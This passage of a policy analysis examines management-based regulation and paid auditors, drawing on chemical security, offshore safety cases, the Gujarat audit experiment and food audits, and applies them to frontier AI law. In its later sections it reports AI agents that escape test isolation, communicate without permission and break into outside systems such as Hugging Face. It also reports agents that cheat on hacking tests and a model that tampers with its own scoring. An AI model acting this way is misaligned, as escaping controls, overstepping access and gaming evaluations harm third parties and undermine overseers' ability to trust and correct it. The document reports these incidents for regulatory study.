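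The queue shortened much faster than GAO expected. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015) estimated that the department could approve the remaining 900 or so plans in 9 to 12 months, because it was approving 80 to 100 a month. Officials attributed the improvement to better guidance and software, smaller inspection teams, and inspectors who helped plants correct their plans during visits. They had also accepted that a plan did not have to be perfect before an inspection. The queue also shrank because about 600 plants had left the programme. Congress authorised an expedited approval route in 2014, but few plants used it, according to another GAO report also titled *Critical Infrastructure Protection*.

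Approval did not guarantee that plants carried out their plans. By February 2015 the department had completed reports on 69 plants inspected after approval, and 34 of them had missed a deadline for at least one promised security measure. A missed measure could be minor, and 69 plants is a small sample of the 1,727 with approved plans by April. The department had issued no enforcement orders, although it could eventually have fined a plant up to $25,000 a day or ordered it to stop operating. It preferred to work with each plant individually. In the decision model described at the start, the expected penalty for not carrying out a plan was therefore very low.

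Other plants may have escaped the requirement because of errors in what they reported. To decide whether a potential toxic release made a plant high-risk, the department used the plant's own estimate of how far away the gas could cause serious harm. GAO recalculated this distance for a sample of plants and estimated that at least 44% of plants with toxic-release chemicals had reported it wrongly. One plant with more than 200,000 pounds of ammonia reported 0.9 miles when the correct figure was at least 2.4 miles.

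Some of these mistakes may have been innocent. When plants calculated the same distance for EPA, they could count dikes and enclosures that would contain an accidental leak. The security programme didn't allow this because it dealt with deliberate releases. Not all the errors made plants look safer, and distance was only one factor in the decision. GAO's best estimate was that the department had placed 85 plants in the wrong category, but the sample was so small that the true number could have been anywhere from 2 to 543.

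### What approval added and how long it lasted

Requiring approval let officials demand changes when firms wanted permission to operate. HSE used it to obtain improvements to platforms, and chemical security inspectors could require a plant to correct its plan if it did not match the fences and locks on site. These were benefits, but no study of the four regimes separates the effect of approval from the effect of having to plan, so nobody knows how many accidents or attacks approval prevented.

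Delay also harmed different people offshore than at chemical plants. An offshore operator without an accepted safety case after November 1995 had to stop work, which gave both the operator and HSE a strong reason to finish on time. It may also have pressured HSE to accept weak cases near the deadline. Chemical plants kept operating while they waited, so delay did their owners little harm, but it left their neighbours relying on security that nobody had reviewed.

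Approval covers only the plan that officials reviewed, and the plant can change soon afterwards. The original offshore regulations therefore required operators to resubmit their safety cases every three years. HSE had accepted the first 225 cases over about 30 months, or seven to eight a month. Reassessing them every three years would mean about six a month, so the workload would hardly have fallen after the first round. Hudson, in *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators*, had already described the initial assessments as "a huge undertaking" for the HSE division that carried them out.

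Later amendments relaxed the three-year requirement. HSE wanted the 2005 revision to free a significant share of the resources it spent assessing safety cases so that it could inspect installations more. According to HSE's *Thorough Reviews*, a safety case now lasts for the life of an installation, but the operator must review it thoroughly and send the regulator a summary. The current rules, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, allow some revisions to take effect without the regulator's acceptance. This seems a sensible use of limited staff, although it relies more on operators to recognise when a change is dangerous.

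The chemical security programme would have had the same problem on a larger scale. At 90 approvals a month, the department would have needed about 32 months to get through its 2,900 high-risk plants once. If every plan had needed fresh approval every two years, the department would have had to approve about 120 a month, and the backlog would have grown. The Congressional Research Service's *Implementation of Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)* (2015) warned that the department would probably have to start reinspecting approved plants before it had finished the first round. A regulator licensing only a few firms, such as frontier AI developers, would have a much shorter queue, but it could still fall behind if their plans changed often.

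Inspections after approval found problems to fix. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which later ran the programme, was carrying out an average of 160 inspections a month before the programme ended. According to CISA, more than a third found security gaps, which then went into the plants' plans. That is more than 50 plants a month with gaps that the original approval had missed or that had appeared since. The agency was defending its own programme, and the figure does not show how serious the gaps were. But if it is even roughly right, approving plans without inspecting the plants afterwards would have left many gaps undetected.

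These inspections stopped when the programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension, but an attempt to bring the bill up in the Senate was blocked two days before the deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security*. CISA said on its *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Statutes* page that it could no longer require plants to carry out the security plans it had approved, and could only encourage them to keep their security measures in place.

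## Can paid auditors judge a firm's risk management?

Judging hazard plans takes expert staff, and the agencies described so far rarely had enough. A regulator can instead make firms hire private auditors, which *Management-Based Regulation* lists as a possible way around limited enforcement resources. By 2003, EPA had experimented with this for its management-based rules. The auditors included insurers' loss prevention engineers. An insurer has to pay when a plant it covers burns down, so its engineers have some reason to look for at least the hazards it insures against.

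Most auditors have weaker reasons to look for problems. The firm under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire another one the next year. Suppose an auditor earns $1,000 a year from a client it expects to keep for three more years, and would lose that client, and so $3,000, by honestly giving it an unfavorable report. Suppose also that the regulator strikes off auditors it catches lying, which costs them $50,000. If the regulator catches only one false report in a hundred, lying costs $500 on average, so the auditor does better by lying. If it catches one in five, lying costs $10,000 on average, and the client would have to add a bribe of more than $7,000 to make it worthwhile. If the regulator also assigned the auditor, so that an unfavorable report could not lose it the client, the bribe would have to exceed $10,000.

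### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested changes of this kind in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court had ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an annual audit from a private firm that they hired and paid. The auditor spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

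The scheme's rules included sensible safeguards. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the Board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

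The study covered 473 plants in two industrial regions and randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the new system and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely auditors' readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

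Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, and many of the false figures were just below the limit. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 6% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so better auditors volunteering for the new system can't explain the drop.

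About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that plants under the new system polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For one common measure of organic waste in water, the standard deviation was 203 milligrams per litre, so a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant.

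The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the Board's penalties. The Board threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in under 10% of cases where its inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where they found pollution above ten times the limit. Accurate audits therefore changed behaviour mainly where a bad reading was likely to bring a severe penalty, as the decision model at the start would predict.

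This is the strongest evidence available on paid auditors, but it has limits. The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. However, reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also account for part of the fall in pollution. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimated fall from 0.21 to 0.11, although the researchers thought those readings were genuine because the plants had long records of violations. The experiment lasted two years, which may be too short for auditors and the people checking them to learn to collude.

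### Who pays and who comes back

Audits of working conditions are harder to verify than pollution readings. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of multinational companies' supplier factories in 66 countries, all carried out by one large auditing firm. By comparing audits of the same factory, the researchers could rule out the possibility that results differed only because some factories were worse than others.

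*Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) reports that factory auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid them than when the buyer did, or about 5.9 instead of 6.5. They recorded 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine auditing courses recorded about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two, but graduate degrees made no detectable difference. The paper presents these findings as support for rotating auditors and for not letting organisations pay their own auditors.

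The effect of payment looks small next to the results from Gujarat. One likely reason is that the Gujarat reform changed several things at once. Another is that Short and colleagues could count only the violations that auditors wrote down. Nobody checked what the auditors had missed, so if they overlooked a locked fire exit regardless of who paid them, the study would not detect it. Auditors have missed such hazards before. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows.

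### Firms that audit themselves

A regulator can also ask firms to audit themselves. Under EPA's Audit Policy, companies that systematically look for their own violations and report them face lower penalties. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) found that plants in the scheme had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators inspected them less. Both effects were strong among plants with clean records, but the paper found no evidence of either among plants with poor records. The published version (Toffel and Short, 2011) is more favourable and reports better compliance among disclosing firms overall.

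In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) followed US plants covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Plants were more likely to keep their promises to regulate themselves if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely to if they had poor records. Self-auditing therefore seems least reliable at the firms that most need checking, and it can't replace government inspection.

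*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) recommends a more independent version for AI companies. Internal auditors would be employees but would report to the board of directors instead of senior management, and whistleblowers could contact them. This would help a board that wants to know about problems its executives play down. But Schuett concedes that senior management can capture internal auditors. A board also has no obvious reason to pass bad news on to a regulator.

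### A "superior" melon farm

The best-documented failure of a private food audit is Jensen Farms in Colorado. In July 2011 an auditor gave its cantaloupe packing plant 96 points out of 100 and a "superior" rating. *Listeria* from the farm's melons then sickened 146 people in 28 states and killed 30 of them, according to Meat+Poultry's *third party food safety audits under scrutiny*. The same audit firm had rated the plant "superior" a year earlier.

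The farm paid the auditor, who also advised it. The owners bought used equipment partly on the auditor's advice, and the FDA later named that equipment as a probable factor in the outbreak (CIDRAP, *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak*, 2012). An FDA official called the arrangement "an inherent conflict of interest" (WRVO, 2012). An auditor who has recommended a machine has a reason not to find fault with it.

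However, an independent auditor might have given the plant a high score too. The audit measured the farm against basic industry standards, not the FDA's guidance on produce safety. According to ABC7, a representative of Primus Labs, the audit company, told congressional investigators that its audits were not meant to help clients improve food safety standards. Retailers still relied on such audits to decide whether food was safe to buy, and the FDA did not regulate the auditors.

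### Following a plan and judging it

An auditor can check whether a firm follows its plan or judge whether the plan is any good, and the two tasks need different skills. At the juice plant described earlier, almost anyone can compare the temperature log with the 72°C limit. But an auditor needs microbiology to judge whether 72°C kills enough bacteria, and must know something the plan's author didn't to notice a hazard that the plan leaves out.

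Suppose a frontier developer's plan requires it to test each new model for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to add safeguards if the model scores above a threshold. An auditor with access to the company's computers can confirm that the tests ran and that the safeguards were on. The auditor will find it much harder to judge whether the tests would detect the ability, whether the threshold is in the right place, and whether the company should be worrying about a different risk. Few people can judge these things well, and regulators and developers are probably already competing to hire them.

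The Gujarat method also works much better for the first task. Two competent engineers who sample the same pipe should get similar numbers, so a large gap suggests that one was careless or dishonest. But reviewers of a safety plan could honestly disagree even if both are competent, and a bonus for agreeing would encourage each to guess what the other will write. A regulator could instead test auditors against known answers. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires the monitor secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. For AI, a regulator could secretly add a flawed test result to the records, or give auditors an old plan whose weaknesses were discovered later. This would catch incompetent auditors as well as dishonest ones, but it could only test for flaws that the regulator already knows about.

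### Auditors in AI law

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan discussion draft of a federal bill that would make audits of frontier developers compulsory (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Developers that make the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire licensed independent auditors every six months to check that they were following their published safety plans. The sponsors later split up the draft and moved its safety rules to the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the Act would require review by "independent verification organizations" and that Obernolte hopes for a hearing in November.

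The draft's weakest point is that auditors would depend on their clients. Developers would hire their own auditors, as plants did under Gujarat's old system, and licensing the auditors may not help much by itself, because Gujarat's were certified too. The government could instead assign auditors at random and pay them from a fund all developers contribute to. With so few developers, the fund would be easy to run, but random assignment would give less protection than it did among Gujarat's hundreds of plants. If three auditors shared six developers, each would have two clients and a reason to avoid falling out with either.

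Rotating auditors is worthwhile but not sufficient, since Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop the false reports. It is also expensive when a new auditor must spend months learning how a company works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better in such cases. The supply-chain result concerned individual auditors who returned to the same factory, so an AI audit firm could keep a client for several years and change only the people it sends, which would be cheaper.

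Random re-checks would probably do more. The draft would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the US Commerce Department, $300 million over three years, and the office could use some of that to repeat parts of each audit. The re-checks would have little force unless the office could revoke an auditor's licence when the results did not match. Heavy liability for auditors makes most sense for false statements of fact, such as certifying that a test ran when it did not. If auditors also faced large damages for honest misjudgements, the good ones might refuse the work.

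The draft's access provisions are strong, because auditors could see all of a developer's records, staff and systems. But this access is of limited use if auditors report their findings only to the developer, which could then keep quiet about them, as the firm in the decision model did about its $2 million hazard. Gujarat's auditors had to send their reports to the Board as well as the plant. AI auditors should likewise report to the government as well as the developer, and should report serious problems immediately. Employees may be less candid with an auditor who reports to the government, but lower penalties for problems that a company discloses first, as in EPA's Audit Policy, would offset some of that.

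Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, less often than the federal draft would, which gives a company's practices more time to drift from its plan. California's AB 1405 deals with a registry of AI auditors, which makes auditors easier to find and track but doesn't by itself change who hires them. According to Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control.

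Even with these protections, auditors under the June draft would mainly check that developers follow their own plans. A developer with a weak plan could pass its audit every six months, much as Jensen Farms earned high marks against an undemanding standard. Someone else would have to judge the plans. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the most likely candidate because it already works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a voluntary basis. To do so, it would need its own experts, and the shortage of such experts is the main reason for using private auditors.

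## Does frontier AI resemble the industries where this approach has been tried?

The main argument for extending management-based regulation to AI comes from Coglianese and Crum. They object to the word "guardrails", which politicians use for almost any proposed AI rule, because a guardrail only works on a road whose course is already known. They prefer "leashes", which would let firms explore freely as long as they kept control of what they built.

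A rule that prescribes equipment or test results depends on a fairly stable class of products that cause known problems for reasons people understand. AI products differ in design, training data and uses, and they change whenever a developer retrains them, so fixed rules can easily miss the problem. For example, if a law banned developers from using race as a variable, a model could still discriminate by relying on zip codes that correlate with race. A management rule would require the firm to look for discrimination whatever its source. In 2018 a self-driving car killed a woman who was crossing a dark road in Arizona, and Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night.

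Coglianese and Crum are writing about AI in general, from film recommendations to delivery robots. The variety of AI products is a strong argument for management rules when thousands of firms build thousands of products, but a weaker one for a handful of frontier developers. Their evidence that management rules reduce risk is Bennear's study of toxic releases and the study of the juice rule. Factories could estimate how many pounds they released, and juice makers had a proven way to kill bacteria. Coglianese and Crum also treat approval of a firm's plan as one of the stronger measures, which a regulator might use when a system has already caused trouble. Their case for management rules therefore does not automatically support licensing every frontier developer.

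### Measuring the danger

Management rules are most attractive when a regulator can't measure the harm or a close proxy for it. The worst harms feared from frontier AI, such as a model helping a terrorist make a biological weapon, are too rare to measure by counting cases. Developers instead test whether a model has dangerous abilities. These tests are useful, but they are much harder to interpret than tests for bacteria on meat.

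*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that the same model does better on many tasks when it has more time to think. A model that scores below a limit on a small computing budget might exceed it on a larger one. Scores can also overstate a model's ability. When OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills in July 2026, most of the agents involved in the incident described below had obtained the correct answers by cheating. Tests of how a model will behave are even less reliable. Anthropic acknowledged that later incidents showed its models to be more severely misaligned (inclined to act against their developer's intentions) than its audits before release had indicated.

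Testing can also be dangerous. Developers often switch off a model's usual safeguards to find out what it can do, and the incidents of 2026 happened during such tests. A regulator that ordered more tests of AI models would therefore be ordering more of a risky activity, whereas swabbing a carcass doesn't contaminate the meat. A developer's hazard plan would have to cover its testing.

Even so, an imperfect measure can be better than none, as *Salmonella* tests were when they identified plants with bad plans. AI developers also record enormous numbers of runs. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. Six cases are too few to show whether a modest improvement had worked. But Anthropic also flagged more than 10% of the training environments it was using, the simulated tasks in which a model practises and earns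 rewards, for faults such as letting the model cheat. If a developer cut that share from 10% to 5%, a random sample of 500 environments would normally be enough to show it. But the developer would decide what counts as a fault, so it could improve the figure by being less strict.

### Few developers, changing methods

Coglianese and Lazer's argument for management rules also depends on firms differing from one another or changing over time. Frontier developers are few and fairly similar. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number in the United States at five to ten. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 was developed in the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The FDA had to look for seafood processors in the telephone book, but an AI regulator could know every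 firm it oversaw. It could study each one in detail, so it would have less need to let firms choose their own methods.

Frontier developers also face some similar hazards. After the incidents of 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) said that outside organisations testing its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards should block internet access by default, check the block before every evaluation, and confirm that each task can be solved, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for other ways to finish it. OpenAI's experience supports the last point. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its hacking test, and these made up 93% of the tasks its agents discussed with one another during the incident. A regulator could turn such practices into fixed rules without waiting for each developer to work them out. Coglianese and Crum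 accept narrow rules of this kind alongside a general duty to manage risk.

The best reply is that frontier technology changes too quickly for such rules to be enough. For several years, developers improved their models mainly through larger pretraining runs, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, so regulators could roughly predict a new model's abilities from the computing power used to train it. Caputo (2025) warns that rules built on this pattern could fail as it ends. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which relied more on later training and on thinking for longer before it answered. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training had almost certainly used less computing power than the threshold in SB 1047, a California bill vetoed that month. Frontier AI meets the condition because its methods change, even though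 the firms are alike.

### What developers know about their own models

Management rules rely on firms understanding their hazards better than the government does. Two incidents in 2026 gave reason to doubt this.

In July, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's agents got around controls meant to isolate them and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI announced its models' role on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

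In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. But the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't understand what the team's finding meant. Staff repaired the affected system and restarted the tests, and the agents soon got out again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. A juice plant would make much the same mistake if it restarted a failed heater without finding out why it had failed.

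OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. According to its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began the review on 23 July and by the next day had identified three incidents in which its models had entered outside organisations' systems, the earliest from April. Neither Anthropic nor the company running the tests had realised that the test machines could reach the internet. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the incidents.

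Anthropic calls the review proactive, which is fair because no victim had complained. Casar (2026), a US congressman, wrote to the company that nothing in its account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. His concern is reasonable because, before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six bad ones. A random sample of a tenth of the runs would still have missed all six about half the time.

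Both companies had the evidence in their records, while a regulator would have had neither the records nor the staff to search them. But having the records did not mean the companies knew what was in them, which supports requiring firms to search their records more than it supports trusting their judgement about which hazards matter. Anthropic found the problem about a day after it started looking, so a rule requiring regular, complete reviews might have revealed the April incident months earlier.

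A regulator could also have had an advantage over each company because it could learn from all of them. If OpenAI had been required to report what its staff saw in May, the government could have told Anthropic to check its tests about two months before Anthropic did. Anthropic worked hard on security that spring, but it says the work missed evaluations, especially those that outside firms ran. As with mercury in fish, careful planning did little about a hazard that the plan left out.

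### Looking for AI's pasteuriser

Hazard planning works best when firms have effective safeguards to put in their plans. Juice makers could heat their juice, but raw oyster processors had no dependable equivalent. For AI, the main candidates are isolating models during tests, filtering their outputs, monitoring their actions and training them to behave well.

Isolation looks most like an industrial control, and engineers understand it well. But a capable agent may search for gaps in it, which bacteria in a heater cannot do. In this respect the closest precedent is the chemical security programme, whose effect on attacks nobody has measured.

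Management rules are well suited to ensuring that a company's safety filters are running, because checking this requires no scientific breakthrough. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on these 133 million chats for about eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. A juice plant that read its thermometer every half hour would have found a cold heater the same morning. Judging how well a filter works is harder. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents, but Casar objects that nobody outside the company can test this claim without the logs.

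Training is the least settled of the four. To find out how much faulty training environments matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model attacked systems outside its test environment and tampered with its own scoring. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. This is good evidence that removing faulty environments helps. But the experiment used an unusually large amount of faulty training, and Anthropic's ordinary models had still broken into real systems. Its staff had also sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments as false alarms. Anthropic describes the field as "unsettled science", and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* acknowledges that the company must improve "quickly and dramatically" in security, safeguards and alignment.

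The best answer to this objection is that chemical plants manage with several imperfect controls. If three controls each fail one time in ten, and the failures are independent, all three fail together only one time in a thousand. Anthropic found that its tests had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the test environment, so adding others was an obvious improvement. But an agent that can get past one control may be good at getting past the next, and then all three would fail together much more often than one time in a thousand. For now, a regulator could reasonably require developers to use several controls, but it couldn't specify a combination known to be enough.

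### Reputation and the race to release

Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts that a firm will manage its hazards voluntarily if doing so pays. A frontier developer has more to lose from a scandal than a small meat plant does. Some of what developers did in 2026 is encouraging. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI delayed its frontier training runs. Before discovering its own incidents, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features.

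Competition creates pressure in the other direction. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch AI's finding that the top position on its capabilities index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024. The median model held that position for about seven weeks. A company that delays a leading model's release by four weeks for checks could lose more than half of a typical lead.

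Suppose delaying a model's release for extra checks would cost its developer $200 million in sales. The checks would cut the chance of an incident by five percentage points, and an incident would cost the developer $2 billion in lost customers and lawsuits. The checks would save the developer $100 million on average, less than the delay would cost, so it would release the model without them. If an incident would also cost everyone else $10 billion, the checks would be worth $600 million to the developer and the public together. To make the developer wait, a regulator would need an expected penalty of more than $100 million for skipping the checks.

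The real figures are unknown, but developers' behaviour suggests that reputation isn't enough. ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, reports that over the past two years all three leading developers have retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them. Anthropic wants a verifiable way for the whole industry to slow down together, to guard against a "race-to-the-bottom". It would need this less if slowing down alone were good for business.

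Companies also suffer reputational damage when they look for problems and tell the public about them. Anthropic might have escaped the criticism if it had never searched its records, because the organisations it reached had not noticed the break-ins. A penalty for shelving plans creates the same incentive to avoid bad news. This incentive puts frontier AI in scenario D, where a regulator has to require firms both to look for hazards and to deal with them.

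### Five-year reviews and seven-week leads

US chemical plants must update their hazard analyses at least every five years. At one change every seven weeks, the leading AI model would change about 37 times in that period. This comparison exaggerates how quickly a frontier developer's hazard analysis would go out of date, because the lead passes between companies and a new leading model isn't necessarily more dangerous than the last. But the analysis would still be badly out of date long before five years had passed.

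But the chemical rules also require a plant to review any significant change before making it, and to begin investigating a near miss within 48 hours. These duties would suit AI much better than the five-yearly review, since they apply whenever the risk changes. For example, a developer could have to review its safeguards before giving agents internet access or using a new training method.

A government office that tried to approve each training environment would fall much further behind than the developers themselves, who have more technical expertise and already struggle to keep up. Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was creating environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes to the environments for about a month while it rebuilt its system, and it made every repaired environment pass a new check before using it again. The office could more realistically judge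 whether a company's own vetting worked, and make the company stop adding environments when the backlog of unvetted ones grew too long.

A rule that requires developers to review changes must also define what counts as a change. Chemical plants can exempt a replacement part that meets the original specification, but an AI developer may adjust a model's training, combine it with other software or let it compute for longer before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a rule tied to each "new model" would run into the problem of deciding when a model is new. They suggest that a developer could report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities in anything it is training, storing or using, and also whenever it makes a decision likely to add substantial capability or risk.

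### Regulating the company or the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks as part of a broader argument that the law should regulate large AI companies instead of particular models. A pill that has left the factory seldom becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does, but a failure inside a bank can quickly make a safe product risky. AI companies also run their products continuously, and some of their risks don't come from any one model. For example, a spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage safety systems.

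The proposal would change which developers a law covers. SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, at a cost of more than $100 million. That threshold leaves unclear whether to count failed training runs or the computing used to generate training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a rule that covers any company spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

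If a company spends $3 billion a year and releases a small but very capable model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the spending rule covers the company and everything it does, but the model rule does not cover that model. If another company spends $400 million a year, including $150 million on one model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the model rule applies and the spending rule does not. A law could use either trigger or both. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that applying company-wide duties to anyone who has trained a large model could be a sensible intermediate step.

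They reject a third option, regulating a developer only once its models show dangerous abilities, because developers would then have a reason not to look for such abilities. This objection is serious for management rules, which depend on developers searching honestly. Under a spending threshold, a developer can't avoid regulation by not searching.

Some objections to regulating companies have fairly good answers. Developers might split their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and the split would be easy to notice in an industry of five to ten firms. Another objection is that government isn't up to the job. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that frontier risks are real but considers existing government institutions poorly equipped to evaluate them. One proposal is a self-regulatory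 organisation, like those in finance, that all frontier developers would have to obey. Lawfare argues that careful design can address the main criticisms of this idea, which are that the industry would capture such a body or that its rules would stifle innovation. Capture seems the bigger worry because, with so few members, two or three could dominate the body.

The hardest objection is that dangerous abilities may spread beyond the regulated companies. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months. Its index measures general capability, so the lag for a particular dangerous ability could be longer or shorter. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. Company rules could still reduce the risks of developers' own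 conduct, such as careless testing, whatever anyone else releases. But if the danger is criminal misuse, strict controls at the leading companies may only delay it by a few months, which would be valuable mainly if governments and businesses used the time to strengthen their defences.

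## What do current AI laws and licensing proposals require of developers' management?

Three American states have enacted laws that require frontier developers to plan for the worst risks from their models. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York and Illinois then adopted much of its wording. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (originally SB 315) phases in its duties during 2027 and 2028.

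All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so they can't stay under the limit by shifting computing to the later stages. The laws place the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write a plan, called a frontier AI framework, for dealing with catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only harm that results from the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. Because the laws name these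 hazards, a developer can't leave them out of its plan the way fish processors left out mercury.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) covers models trained with less computation, since it presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The safety and security chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, sets out how a company can meet the Act's duties. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create federal duties similar to those in state laws.

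### Six questions about each law

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code | FRONTIER Act (bill as introduced) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Must there be a plan?** | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | The Act requires risk assessment and mitigation; the Code adds a written framework | Yes, and it must meet federal minimum rules |
| **Must an official approve it?** | No | No | No | No | No |
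| **Must the developer follow it?** | Yes | Yes | Yes | The Act's duties bind all providers; Code signatories also commit to following their frameworks | Yes |
| **Who checks?** | No routine checker; the Attorney General can sue | A state office receives reports; the Attorney General can sue | A yearly private auditor; the Attorney General can sue | The European Commission's AI Office | A yearly private auditor, plus a licensed verifier at the largest companies |
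| **Maximum penalty for breaking the main duties** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | $1 million per violation per day |
| **Can an official stop the activity?** | The Act gives no such power | The Act gives no such power | The Act gives no such power | Yes, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Yes, but only for an imminent catastrophic risk |

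None of the enacted laws makes an approved plan a condition of operating. The state laws require developers to write a plan and follow it, but not to have it approved.

New York and Illinois come closest to requiring a licence. From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The federal Administrative Procedure Act defines "license" so broadly that a registration like this would count as one if a federal agency ran it.

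But the statement contains nothing about safety. It gives the developer's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. Neither law lists poor risk management as a reason to reject it. Illinois also requires the statement a year before it requires a plan, so a developer could comply with the Illinois law throughout 2027 without a plan. A developer that never files faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus the costs it owes.

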